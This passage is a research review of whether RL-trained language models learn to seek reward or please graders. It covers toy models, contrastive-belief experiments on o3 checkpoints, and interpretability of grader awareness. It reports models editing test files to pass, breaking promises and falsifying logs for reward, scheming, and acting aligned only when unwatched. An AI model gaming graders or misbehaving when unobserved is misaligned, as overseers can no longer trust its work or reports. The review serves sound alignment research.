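A policy can end up less rater-seeking than its reward model if its training prompts cover only subjects that raters judge well. Suppose the reward model learned from comparisons on all kinds of questions, and raters preferred accurate answers when they could check them but confident answers, even wrong ones, when they could not. A policy trained only on the checkable questions never receives the scores that favour confident errors. If it learns to be accurate in general, it will tell a user that historians disagree about the cause of a war, even though the reward model would score a firm but false answer higher.

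This requires training prompts that leave out the questions raters misjudge, which is hard to arrange for a general assistant because many users want advice or explanations that a rater can't verify in a few minutes. On tasks like these, Wen and colleagues found that policies became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

The policy must also learn to be accurate in a way that carries over to new subjects. Accurate answers to checkable questions are usually confident too, so training could strengthen a habit of answering confidently along with accuracy.

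A model's accuracy on one set of prompts can fail to carry over to another, even when both contain the same questions. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when the prompt began with "Distribution: A" and refused when it began with "Distribution: B". "Bob" did the opposite. The model answered as each character about half the time.

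The team then trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions with the A label only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions with the A label and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions with the B label. Training on the B label had the reverse effect. The grader's rule would have rewarded correct answers under either label, so the policy generalized very differently from its grader under the untrained label. The team deliberately built this split into the model and don't expect natural failures to look much like it. The experiment shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often it occurs.

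### A policy that follows new graders

The policy could instead become more rater-seeking than its reward model, at least with respect to the raters it infers from the prompt. If training uses many graders and the prompts contain clues about which one applies, the policy could learn to infer what the grader wants and supply it. Suppose that after release a prompt includes a warning that a panel will mark down any answer that hedges, and the policy drops its hedges, including those that accuracy requires. The reward model might still score the hedged answer higher, because its weights are fixed and its training comparisons never involved this panel.

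If the prompt had described the grader as a fact-checker instead, the same policy might have given more accurate answers than those the reward model scores highest, because it is rater-seeking only when it believes its grader shares the raters' mistakes.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that developers could redirect such a policy with very little training, or none. The policy would only need to update its belief about what earns reward, and could then reason about how to get it. The essay suggests that developers reserve a trusted part of the prompt for honest descriptions of how they will score the work. But outsiders who could credibly promise reward might redirect the policy too. The policy would try to do well only where someone might check, so its work on hard-to-verify problems, such as AI safety research, could look good even when it isn't.

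In ordinary RLHF, where one reward model scores every response, looking for clues about the grader increases the policy's reward less than it would with many graders. The policy and the reward model may also differ less than the example suggests, because the reward model reads the prompt too. A description of the panel might therefore shift its scores, although no comparison trained it to respond that way.

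### Selection by behaviour

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, give a general argument for expecting policies that pursue reward. Their argument concerns cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that influence its actions, such as a habit of agreeing or a tendency to reason about the grader. Training strengthens a pattern when the actions it causes earn reward. To predict which patterns will influence a model after release, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph from the model's actions, through their effects on its reward, to the pattern's later influence. They then look for the patterns that would cause the actions that do most to preserve that influence.

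In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score, and some of the tests are faulty. A pattern that aims only at correct code loses reward whenever a faulty test requires the wrong output, while a pattern that aims at reward passes the faulty tests too and also produces whatever the reward model scores highly. Selection therefore works against goodness-tracking wherever the grader makes mistakes that the policy encounters in training.

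Several kinds of policy could earn the maximum reward. Fitness-seekers aim at reward, or at something closely tied to keeping their influence. Schemers want something that surviving training would help them achieve, such as long-term power. Kludges are collections of narrower motivations and habits that together produce the best-scoring behaviour. Since all of these act alike in training, which one emerges depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. These include the habits left by pretraining, how simply a network can represent a cognitive pattern, and how quickly the pattern runs. Mallen and Shlegeris compare training to Bayesian inference, with reward as the evidence, and stress that a pattern can earn the most reward and still not end up in the trained policy.

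Mallen and Shlegeris's case against kludges resembles the point Turner acknowledged about varied training tasks. When a policy has no suitable habit for a new task but can work out what would earn reward, training strengthens that general ability instead. They compare this with pretraining, where language models mostly learn general rules instead of memorizing texts. One commenter replied that models do memorize some of their training text, and that the memorized share seems to grow with model size.

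The paper also concedes that developers might use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case one motivation for each could be enough. Ordinary RLHF fits that description well, but the paper's argument is stronger for a model trained on thousands of coding and research tasks with different graders.

The causal graph rules out very little by itself. Mallen and Shlegeris define a motivation so broadly that any behaviour fits, since each output can count as its own goal. Most of the prediction therefore comes from the priors, which researchers understand much less well. One prior favours schemers because many different long-term goals would lead to scheming. A commenter objected that counting goals this way is meaningless without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn.

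Mallen and Shlegeris list further limits of their model. The order of events in training may matter, because a policy that gets caught cheating early may never try a subtler form of cheating that would have earned more reward. Their model also leaves out reflection, which the commenter who curated the post on the forum expected to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful AI systems.

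Training might change a policy's beliefs instead of its aims. A helpful policy that loses reward for refusing to hard-code the answer to a faulty test may come to believe that its developers want hard-coded answers. Similarly, a policy might agree with mistaken users because it believes they want agreement. Such a policy is rater-seeking in its outputs but doesn't aim at reward, and it might change its behaviour if users convinced it that they wanted corrections.

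In *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, Mallen later wrote that this line of work had neglected kludges and relied too heavily on an idealized policy that understands its own training perfectly. Mallen wrote that current models care more about their "score" than about "reward", to the extent that they care about either, and placed them somewhere between a kludge and an explicit reward-seeker.

### What a fitness-seeker might aim at

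Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that there is no special reason to expect such a policy to aim for training reward. The policy might instead care only about what reinforces its current action, or about staying in use after release. Like training reward, these aims are simple and apply on every training task.

A policy that aims at training reward and one that aims to stay in use would behave differently wherever reward differs from the approval of people outside training. Suppose the reward model scores carefully hedged answers highly, but the staff who test the policy before release prefer blunt ones. The first policy would hedge, while the second would be blunt when it thought these staff were reading, and so would match human approval where the reward model's scores do not.

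Testing also affects which policies developers keep. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a policy high reward for harmful behaviour. A policy that seeks only immediate reward should accept, which would show developers that something was wrong. A policy that seeks to stay in use should refuse. If developers keep retraining until a policy passes, they may select for policies that seek the developers' approval instead of the grader's. The test assumes that the policy believes the offer, but it may not, especially if developers have trained it on such tests before.

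Redwood Research calls it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise. Under inoculation prompting, for example, the instructions permit cheating, so a policy that simply follows them can also earn nearly the maximum reward.

### When reasoning about reward takes over

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns part of the selection argument into equations. Let p be the probability that a policy reasons about reward in a given response. Let s be its average reward when it does, and l its average reward when it relies on local skill instead. Then

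expected reward = p·s + (1 − p)·l

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, so the model writes them as logistic functions of parameters that can take any value: p = σ(a), s = σ(b) and l = σ(c). The slope of σ(a) is p(1 − p), and the other two work the same way. Gradient ascent on expected reward therefore changes the parameters at these rates, each multiplied by a learning rate:

- a changes at p(1 − p)(s − l)
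- b changes at p·s(1 − s)
- c changes at (1 − p)·l(1 − l)

Reasoning about reward becomes more common only while it earns more reward than local skill does. Each skill improves faster the more often the policy uses it. An earlier calculation in this reference assumed that reasoning about the grader has a fixed advantage, but that advantage may disappear as the policy gets better at the task without such reasoning.

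Suppose p = 0.01, s = 0.6 and l = 0.3, with equal learning rates. Reasoning about reward earns twice as much as local skill, but its parameter a grows at only 0.003, while c grows at 0.208, about 70 times as fast. In a numerical solution of the equations, p has risen only from 1% to about 1.01% by the time local skill also earns 0.6. Local skill then pulls ahead, and reasoning about reward becomes rarer. If p had started at 50%, a would have grown at 0.075, b at 0.12 and c at 0.105. Skill at earning reward through such reasoning would have improved faster than local skill, and the reasoning would have taken over.

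A rare pattern can catch up if what the policy learns on one task carries over to others. Suppose there are N similar training environments, and a fraction t of the progress in each carries over to every other. Adding these contributions multiplies a parameter's rate of change by 1 + (N − 1)t. If reasoning about reward and the skill that goes with it carry over completely, and local skill not at all, 70 environments raise a's initial rate of change to match c's. Reasoning about reward then takes over in the example. If only the tendency to reason about reward carries over, and not the skill, p rises to just over 2% before local skill overtakes it.

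*Physics of RL* predicts from this that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The number of environments needed rises as the starting value of *p* falls, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. The equations suggest this is because, while *p* is small, the push on *a* is proportional to *p* times the number of environments, so a pattern that starts ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many environments. The relationship also held in simulations where environments varied in difficulty and in how much they had in common, as long as reasoning about reward gave an advantage on average and carried over at least as well as local skill.

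### What the toy model assumes

The conclusion holds only if reasoning about reward carries over to new environments better than other skills do. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with reward, also generalizes well. If checking facts or following instructions carries over just as well as reasoning about reward, extra environments speed up every parameter equally. Training then finishes sooner, but the outcome is the same because c still starts 70 times faster than a.

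The same commenter noted that the model includes no penalty for reasoning about reward. Knowing that a grader rewards working programs doesn't write the program, so a policy that reasons about its grader still needs ordinary programming skill. If such reasoning mostly relies on ordinary skill and adds little reward, the policy would do better to skip it and improve the skill. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that it is unrealistic for its two skills to improve separately, but concludes instead that reward-seeking would win more easily if ordinary skill also raised s while skill at reasoning about reward did nothing for l. Which effect matters more depends on how much reward the reasoning adds once the policy is competent. It might add a lot when test scripts contain errors, and very little when the grader only checks a sum.

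The model also classifies each response as either reward-seeking or not, although a response may mention the grader and then ignore it. In the comments, its author explained that the model only distinguishes policies that think about the grading process and optimize for it from policies that simply take high-reward actions. A policy that asks what a good reward model would favour therefore counts as reward-seeking and might behave very well. Another commenter objected that this conflates whether a policy plans ahead with whether it treats its grader as something it could change. A policy can plan elaborately to satisfy a grader that it never thinks of altering.

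*Physics of RL* describes the model as a source of hypotheses and recommends testing it on small language models. Researchers would fine-tune a model to reason about reward often enough that a short training run would have an effect, then measure the advantage this gives and how well it carries over to tasks left out of training.

### Why reasoning about reward might stay rare

A low starting probability matters even more when several policies earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under idealized training, the more common of two equally rewarded policies keeps becoming more common relative to the other, because each policy gains in proportion to how often the model already uses it. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model answers out of a wish to help 20% of the time and out of a wish to please its grader 1% of the time. Both kinds of answer always score 1,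 and the other 79% score 0. By the time 99% of answers score 1, the ratio between the two policies has grown from 20 to 1 to more than 300 to 1.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) applies the same mathematics to motives. In its simulation, an aligned and a misaligned pattern succeed equally often on training tasks but behave differently elsewhere. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two had identical success rates throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well on new tasks. When training uses small random samples instead of the exact average, chance in the first few steps can also determine which pattern dominates.

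A head start protects a disposition much less when the rewards differ. Geodesic also simulates a model that can earn an average reward of 0.8 by attempting tasks properly, or 1 by cheating. If cheating is rare enough at first, the model learns to do the tasks properly, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in their idealized setting, every policy that earns less than the highest reward eventually disappears. A helpful disposition can therefore survive a long training run if the grader almost never rewards a mistake, or if training stops early enough.

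A KL penalty can preserve the starting proportions better than this suggests. In the earlier example, responses that reason about reward earn 0.6 on average and the rest earn 0.3. If these averages are success rates on a single prompt, with success scored 1 and failure 0, then successful responses that reason about reward make up 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.6% of the base policy's output, and other successful responses make up 0.99 × 0.3 = 29.7%. The tilted policy removes most of the failures but keeps the ratio between these two groups, so reasoning about reward rises from 1% to at most about 2% of responses, however strong the tilt.

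The penalty gives no such protection on prompts where honest attempts always fail. If a faulty test rejects every correct program, all the successful responses exploit the fault, and a strong tilt toward reward makes nearly all of the policy's responses exploit it too. The calculation also assumes exact optimization with a penalty, and some recent training recipes omit the penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues found that on-policy training tends to stay near the base policy even without one, but this isn't guaranteed.

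A weaker argument against rater-seeking is that it takes extra reasoning, which uses computation the policy could apply to the task. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* recounts a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In his example, a network has 1,000 layers, and a schemer needs at least ten serial steps to decide to play along with training. A policy that simply wants reward needs fewer steps, and a habit needs fewer still. Ten steps matter much less to a model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, unless developers penalize length. In the toy model, a penalty of 0.05 would cut the initial advantage of reasoning about reward from 0.3 to 0.25. That changes little at first, but the same penalty could remove the advantage entirely once local skill has almost caught up.

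Developers also give models helpful dispositions before and during reinforcement learning by training them on example answers and written descriptions of how they should behave. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that this may make the intended motivations likely from the start. A commenter considered this training the most promising approach available and thought it fits poorly into a theory built around reward.

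These arguments mostly show that a policy may not be reward-seeking. It could still be rater-seeking out of habit, even if it rarely reasons about graders. For the policy to be less rater-seeking than its reward model, its habits must come from prompts where the accurate answer is also the one raters approve of, or from pretraining that already favoured accuracy.

### Pleasing the grader only when one seems present

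A policy may also combine these possibilities. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which a commenter on *RL creates split personas* quotes, describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained on many real examples of reward hacking. The model did what it believed would earn reward, even when this was harmful or clearly against its developers' wishes. But it appeared aligned in situations with no strong hint of reward or grading.

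On ordinary questions from users, a policy like this could track goodness more closely than its reward model does, then become rater-seeking as soon as a prompt looked like a test. How often this happens after release depends partly on how the policy responds to evidence that training is over. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that some fitness-seekers might act as if they were in training however strong that evidence was, because a policy that stopped doing so whenever it thought training was over would sometimes be wrong and lose reward. Others might give more weight to their remaining motives as they became more confident that nobody was grading them. Redwood Research notes that the pressure toward the first kind may be weak, because the evidence of release a model sees during training may never be as strong as the evidence it sees afterward.

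Researchers disagree about whether a policy with such varied behaviour has learned one general disposition to work out what the current grader will reward, or several separate personas, each tied to a type of situation. Separate personas would easily explain behaviour that has nothing to do with a grader, such as a hidden response to a trigger word. They less clearly explain why models talk more about graders as training goes on, although one participant suggested that such talk may help a model justify whatever its training rewarded.

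The same discussion proposes a way to tell them apart. Researchers would take a model that often reasons about graders, train it to use very simple language whenever a user mentions a giraffe, and then ask it what the grader wants. If the model answered that the grader wants simple language when a giraffe is mentioned, it would probably be storing the new habit as a fact about the grader. If it followed the habit but couldn't connect it with the grader, the training would more likely have created a separate habit.

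## Measurements of reward-seeking in trained models

Experiments can partly settle whether training produces policies that act on beliefs about their graders. Researchers have changed what a model believes about its grader, counted how often its written reasoning mentions grading, and inspected its internal activity.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The simplest test for reward-seeking would describe the grader's preferences in the prompt and check whether the model follows them. Højmark and colleagues found that this test can fail because models recognize it. In one case, a model followed the user's preference over the grader's because it expected graders to reward that choice, so its reward-seeking looked like evidence against reward-seeking.

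The team therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many invented articles, memos and textbooks written as though some claim were true. The model learns the claim as background knowledge, so the later test prompt doesn't have to mention it. The documents described what graders and other parties prefer but never how an AI system behaves, because the model could have copied any behaviour they described.

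Most of the claims concerned programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. Neither is more correct, so a model that ignores its grader has no reason to switch when it learns which one the grader prefers. The other two choices were between single and double quotation marks, and between code that catches errors and code that stops when one occurs.

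Claims about the grader alone gave ambiguous results, because a model that learns that graders like comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and began to write comprehensions.

In contrastive synthetic document finetuning, the documents therefore describe two parties who want opposite things. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while another copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is

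(rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them)

If the two copies write comprehensions 70% and 40% of the time, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean that the model's output matched users' preferences over the grader's. Both copies might write more comprehensions because all the documents discuss them, but shared effects like this tend to cancel when the two rates are subtracted.

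Højmark and colleagues also report the gap in log-odds, because percentage-point differences between rates near 0% or between rates near 100% are necessarily small. A rise from 95% to 99% is only 4 percentage points, but it adds 1.65 to the log-odds, about as much as a rise from 50% to 84%.

The grader's rival was either the worldwide community of people who use language models for coding, OpenAI's leadership, or an invented EU regulation. The regulation served as a control because it has little relevance to a model writing code. Each copy trained on roughly 9,000 documents, half about the grader and half about its rival.

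The seasons question could distinguish reward-seeking from a wish to serve users if a copy of the model learned that the grader rewards agreement but users want corrections. A policy that serves users would then correct the user, while a reward-seeking one would agree.

### Checks on models with known preferences

A gap in the grader's favour might come from the documents rather than the model, for instance if the documents about the grader were more convincing. To check, the team fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they collected examples in which the model acted for that party, then rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the party looked like the model's own aim.

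On short Python problems, the method always correctly identified whether a model had been trained to please the grader or users. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by a gap of 81 points when choosing between comprehensions and loops. But on three other sets of coding tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and fine-tuning reduced this preference without eliminating it. The sign of a single gap is therefore hard to interpret, and a change in the gap over training is better evidence.

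These versions learned from fairly few examples, so their preferences may be shallower than any that reinforcement learning produces. A harder check used two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Unit tests supplied the reward, and both models learned to get it by editing the test files.

Højmark and colleagues compared each of these models with its unmodified original, averaging the grader's gap in comprehensions over its three rivals. Learning to cheat raised the gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that Kimi learned less from the training. OpenAI's leadership was also less relevant to Kimi, although this was true both before and after the training. On one set of agentic tasks, Kimi's gap did not grow, but the estimates were very uncertain.

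The documents never mentioned the cheating methods these models had learned. A habit of editing test files would not by itself explain why a model changed its coding style after learning about a grader's preferences. Unit tests also do not check whether a working program uses a loop or a comprehension. Training on the tests had therefore made the models more responsive to preferences that the tests did not measure.

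### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints from the part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over the tasks, the gap between the grader and each of its three rivals grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed small and changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but results were mixed on ordinary agentic programming and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

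The increase might have occurred simply because later checkpoints remembered the documents better. The small gaps between other parties are weaker evidence against this than they may appear, because a model with no preference between users and OpenAI's leadership would show no gap between them even if it remembered what each wants. Højmark and colleagues examined better recall, longer reasoning and several other explanations separately, and judged that none accounted for the increase.

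They also used the method on honesty. In the task with the promise, the model has to assure a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish its coding assignment only by using the tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

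| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The change in beliefs multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The effect was also small early and large late in a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

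Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often as the copy that learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, which complicates these results. Only the belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour much. This would make sense if the checkpoint already expected its grader to reward finished tasks, as graders of coding tasks usually do.

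At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than before they read the documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty and promises made the model more honest, regardless of what it learned about the grader. The 40% figure therefore doesn't show what the early checkpoint would do if it merely came to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task. The gap between the two copies is more reliable because both read about honesty, but it could still be misleading if one set of documents increased honesty more than the other.

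Both copies came from the same checkpoint, so the same graders had shaped them, and those graders would score a given action the same whichever copy took it. Yet one copy usually broke the promise and the other usually kept it. Unless the original graders were indifferent between the two actions, at least one copy was following a false belief about the grader rather than doing what those graders would score highest.

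The experiment created that false belief, so it doesn't show how often models hold one without such training. It also covers a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The researchers revised their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either little reward-seeking or badly chosen documents. Some tasks rarely elicited the new beliefs. The researchers also didn't broadly compare the fine-tuned copies with the originals on unrelated prompts, which might have revealed other changes.

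### What models write about their graders

Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is an easier way to look for reward-seeking. The counts from o3's training described earlier, published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, covered reasoning about grading or oversight that was not part of the scenario in the prompt. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this metagaming, a term from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the story to choose a character's action. Reasoning can count as metagaming even if the model guesses wrong about the grader or hasn't decided whether it is in training, under evaluation or in ordinary use.

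Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that metagaming and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model might reason about its grader and then ignore it, or even act contrary to what the grader rewards. Another might follow a grader described in the prompt without reasoning about anything outside the scenario.

Reading a model's reasoning can also miss reward-seeking. In tests designed to reveal it, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of their responses but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Over training, o3 also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for graders or overseers outside the scenario. A search for "grader" would have missed these words, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice the pattern.

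The growth in metagaming depended on the model's incentives. In one test, o3 would not be deployed, according to the prompt, if it scored above a threshold on a set of questions. Reasoning about being evaluated became much more common as training went on. There was no such increase when the prompt attached the same consequence to scoring below the threshold. Training apparently made the model more inclined to consider whether it was being evaluated, but the model became little better at telling real transcripts from evaluations when asked to.

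Later training, including safety training, had inconsistent effects. The table compares the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released, giving the share of responses that contained metagaming and, where OpenAI reports it, the share with misaligned actions:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
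|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Questions where a high score prevents deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Safety training may have taught the model to be honest on the log test for the sake of honesty, or to expect a reward for honesty and stop writing about that expectation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. The contrastive method could help, because a model that was honest only for the reward should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. However, the o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues tested all came from before safety training.

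Metagaming was far rarer in real use than in alignment tests. Reviewers confirmed it in about 1 in 10,000 conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 3 in 10,000 of the assistant's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. These two rates can't be compared with each other because one is per conversation and the other per turn, and they come from different models. The rates in alignment tests are a poor guide to ordinary use because researchers chose those tests to reveal problems, and the tests put the model in unusual situations with strong incentives.

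### A dispute over what counts as metagaming

One critic of this work objects that the definition of metagaming relies on a boundary that only the person writing the prompt can draw. Two people might give a model the same programming task. One regards the later grading as separate from the task, while the other thinks doing the job well includes considering how someone will judge the result. The same reasoning would be metagaming for the first person but not for the second, and the model has no information about which of them wrote the prompt.

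The critic's main example is a transcript in which o3 was asked whether some text was part of a process developers use to oversee its behaviour. To answer, o3 had to reason about who had written the question and why, so the critic thinks it makes little sense to count this as reasoning from outside the scenario.

One of the researchers replied that the term needs a better definition but still describes something real in clearer cases. For example, a model given an ordinary capability test may reason that it shouldn't cheat because someone could be monitoring its actions, although nothing in the task mentions monitoring. The researcher added that the disputed transcript was meant to show how tangled such reasoning can be, and that the original work explicitly says metagaming is not harmful in itself.

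The objection weakens the exact percentages more than the trend. A judge that applied the same loose definition to every checkpoint could still detect a real increase, although the share of responses it counted would depend on how loose the definition was. The objection matters less for the contrastive method, which measures behaviour and doesn't require anyone to classify the model's thoughts.

The same critic accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants when a task looks graded, but argues that in everyday use they mostly follow fixed habits left by training. For example, a chatbot may keep using a stock phrase after the user has complained about it and the chatbot has correctly explained why it doesn't work. A policy that flexibly pursued approval would drop the phrase. Other users of the same models report that the models cheat fairly often in ordinary coding work, especially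 on long tasks with little supervision. Both accounts could be accurate, since a policy may seek reward in some settings and follow habits in others.

### Grader awareness inside Claude Mythos 5

A model may also represent its grader without writing about it. Anthropic looked for such grader awareness in the internal activations of Claude Mythos 5 and described the results in the model's June 2026 system card. It analyzed a different version of the model from the one it released, and warns that the differences could significantly change the results.

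The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's activations at a given token into a short description in English. Anthropic applied it to 50 random tokens from each response to a coding task used in training. A Claude model then read the descriptions and judged whether the response involved unwritten grader awareness. The judge called the awareness nominal if the model merely represented that someone would grade its work, and exploitative if the model was considering how to satisfy the grader.

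The tool's descriptions sometimes include made-up details, so Anthropic checked them against a simpler measure. The researchers recorded how activations changed when a sentence about writing code also mentioned grading, for instance by a language model acting as judge. They then looked for the same change during real tasks. In the tasks where grader awareness was common, the change was stronger in responses that the tool had flagged.

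Anthropic had already sorted its coding tasks by how likely they were to encourage exploitation of model graders. Grader awareness was more common in the high-risk group, and exploitative awareness appeared almost only there. Within that group, both nominal and exploitative awareness became more common during training, and nominal awareness increased more. A monitor given only the model's written reasoning also showed an increase, but it flagged far fewer responses.

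To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the corresponding activations while the model worked on a sample of high-risk tasks. The model less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or announced that it had followed the user's instructions. The reward for its behaviour also fell, most sharply when Anthropic suppressed the activations most specific to exploiting a judge. The content of the solutions changed much less than their presentation.

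This is evidence that the model's presentation habits depended partly on representing a grader. If it had learned only to announce its compliance at the end of every task, suppressing activations related to grading should have made little difference. The evidence is not conclusive, because those activations may also carry other information, such as how formal a report should be.

Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of the model's real use inside the company. To test whether the setting was responsible, it made some training prompts resemble real use by adding more realistic user messages and parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The three habits became less common and the training reward fell, but grader awareness dropped only modestly, so other features of the prompts must also have affected the habits.

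The lower reward suggests that the policy did less of what its grader rewards when the same tasks looked like ordinary work. A policy that had fully adopted the grader's criteria would have earned as much reward under the new prompts. The comparison is imperfect because changing a prompt can also change how a grader scores the response.

Anthropic notes that the habits were not obviously desirable, so losing them outside training may be an improvement. It saw no severe increase in misaligned tendencies when it suppressed grader awareness, and it considers the effects it found mostly superficial. It has not reported an experiment that strengthens grader awareness to see whether the model exploits its tasks more.

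### Newer Claude models

Most published figures for more recent models concern evaluation awareness, a model's belief that someone is testing it. This overlaps with grader awareness but doesn't require a view about what earns reward. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, which come from an automated review of the model's internal activity during simulated audits. The review found that in 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The share was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

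As cheema points out, these figures don't show the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Suspecting a test might make a model act more honestly or work harder to pass.

In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in a task, with and without a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the sentence added, the share of attempts that took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

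The result could mean that the policy avoids shortcuts when it believes someone is scoring its conduct, or that it took the sentence as a hint about what the user wanted. The contrastive method was designed to remove this ambiguity. The experiment covers one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

### Beliefs about learned reward models

Most of these measurements involve graders other than the learned reward models used in RLHF. Højmark and colleagues' documents described an automated code grader, and unit tests rewarded the two models that learned to cheat. Anthropic's high-risk tasks used models as graders, and the sentences in its simpler measure refer to a language model judge. Reward-seeking learned from tests or judges might not extend to chat. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to coding and suggest that a model trained with RLHF may be most aware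 of what earns reward in conversation.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented documents about biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model went on to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents. For example, if the documents had claimed that reward models give higher scores to answers that end with a proverb, a model that generalized in this way would start to add proverbs even if the later training had never rewarded them.

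A model that believes reward models have a certain bias could exploit that bias even if the reward model that trained it did not have it. A policy can therefore become more rater-seeking than its own reward model in some respects by believing false claims about what reward models score highly. Marks and colleagues deliberately trained their model to exploit biases, so their experiment shows that this generalization is possible but not that ordinary RLHF produces it.

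None of these studies compares a policy's rater-seeking with that of its own reward model. A direct comparison would need prompts on which raters tend to share the user's mistake. If the policy agreed with users on those prompts more often than its reward model's scores and its own starting behaviour could explain, contrastive finetuning could test whether the policy's beliefs about the grader were responsible.
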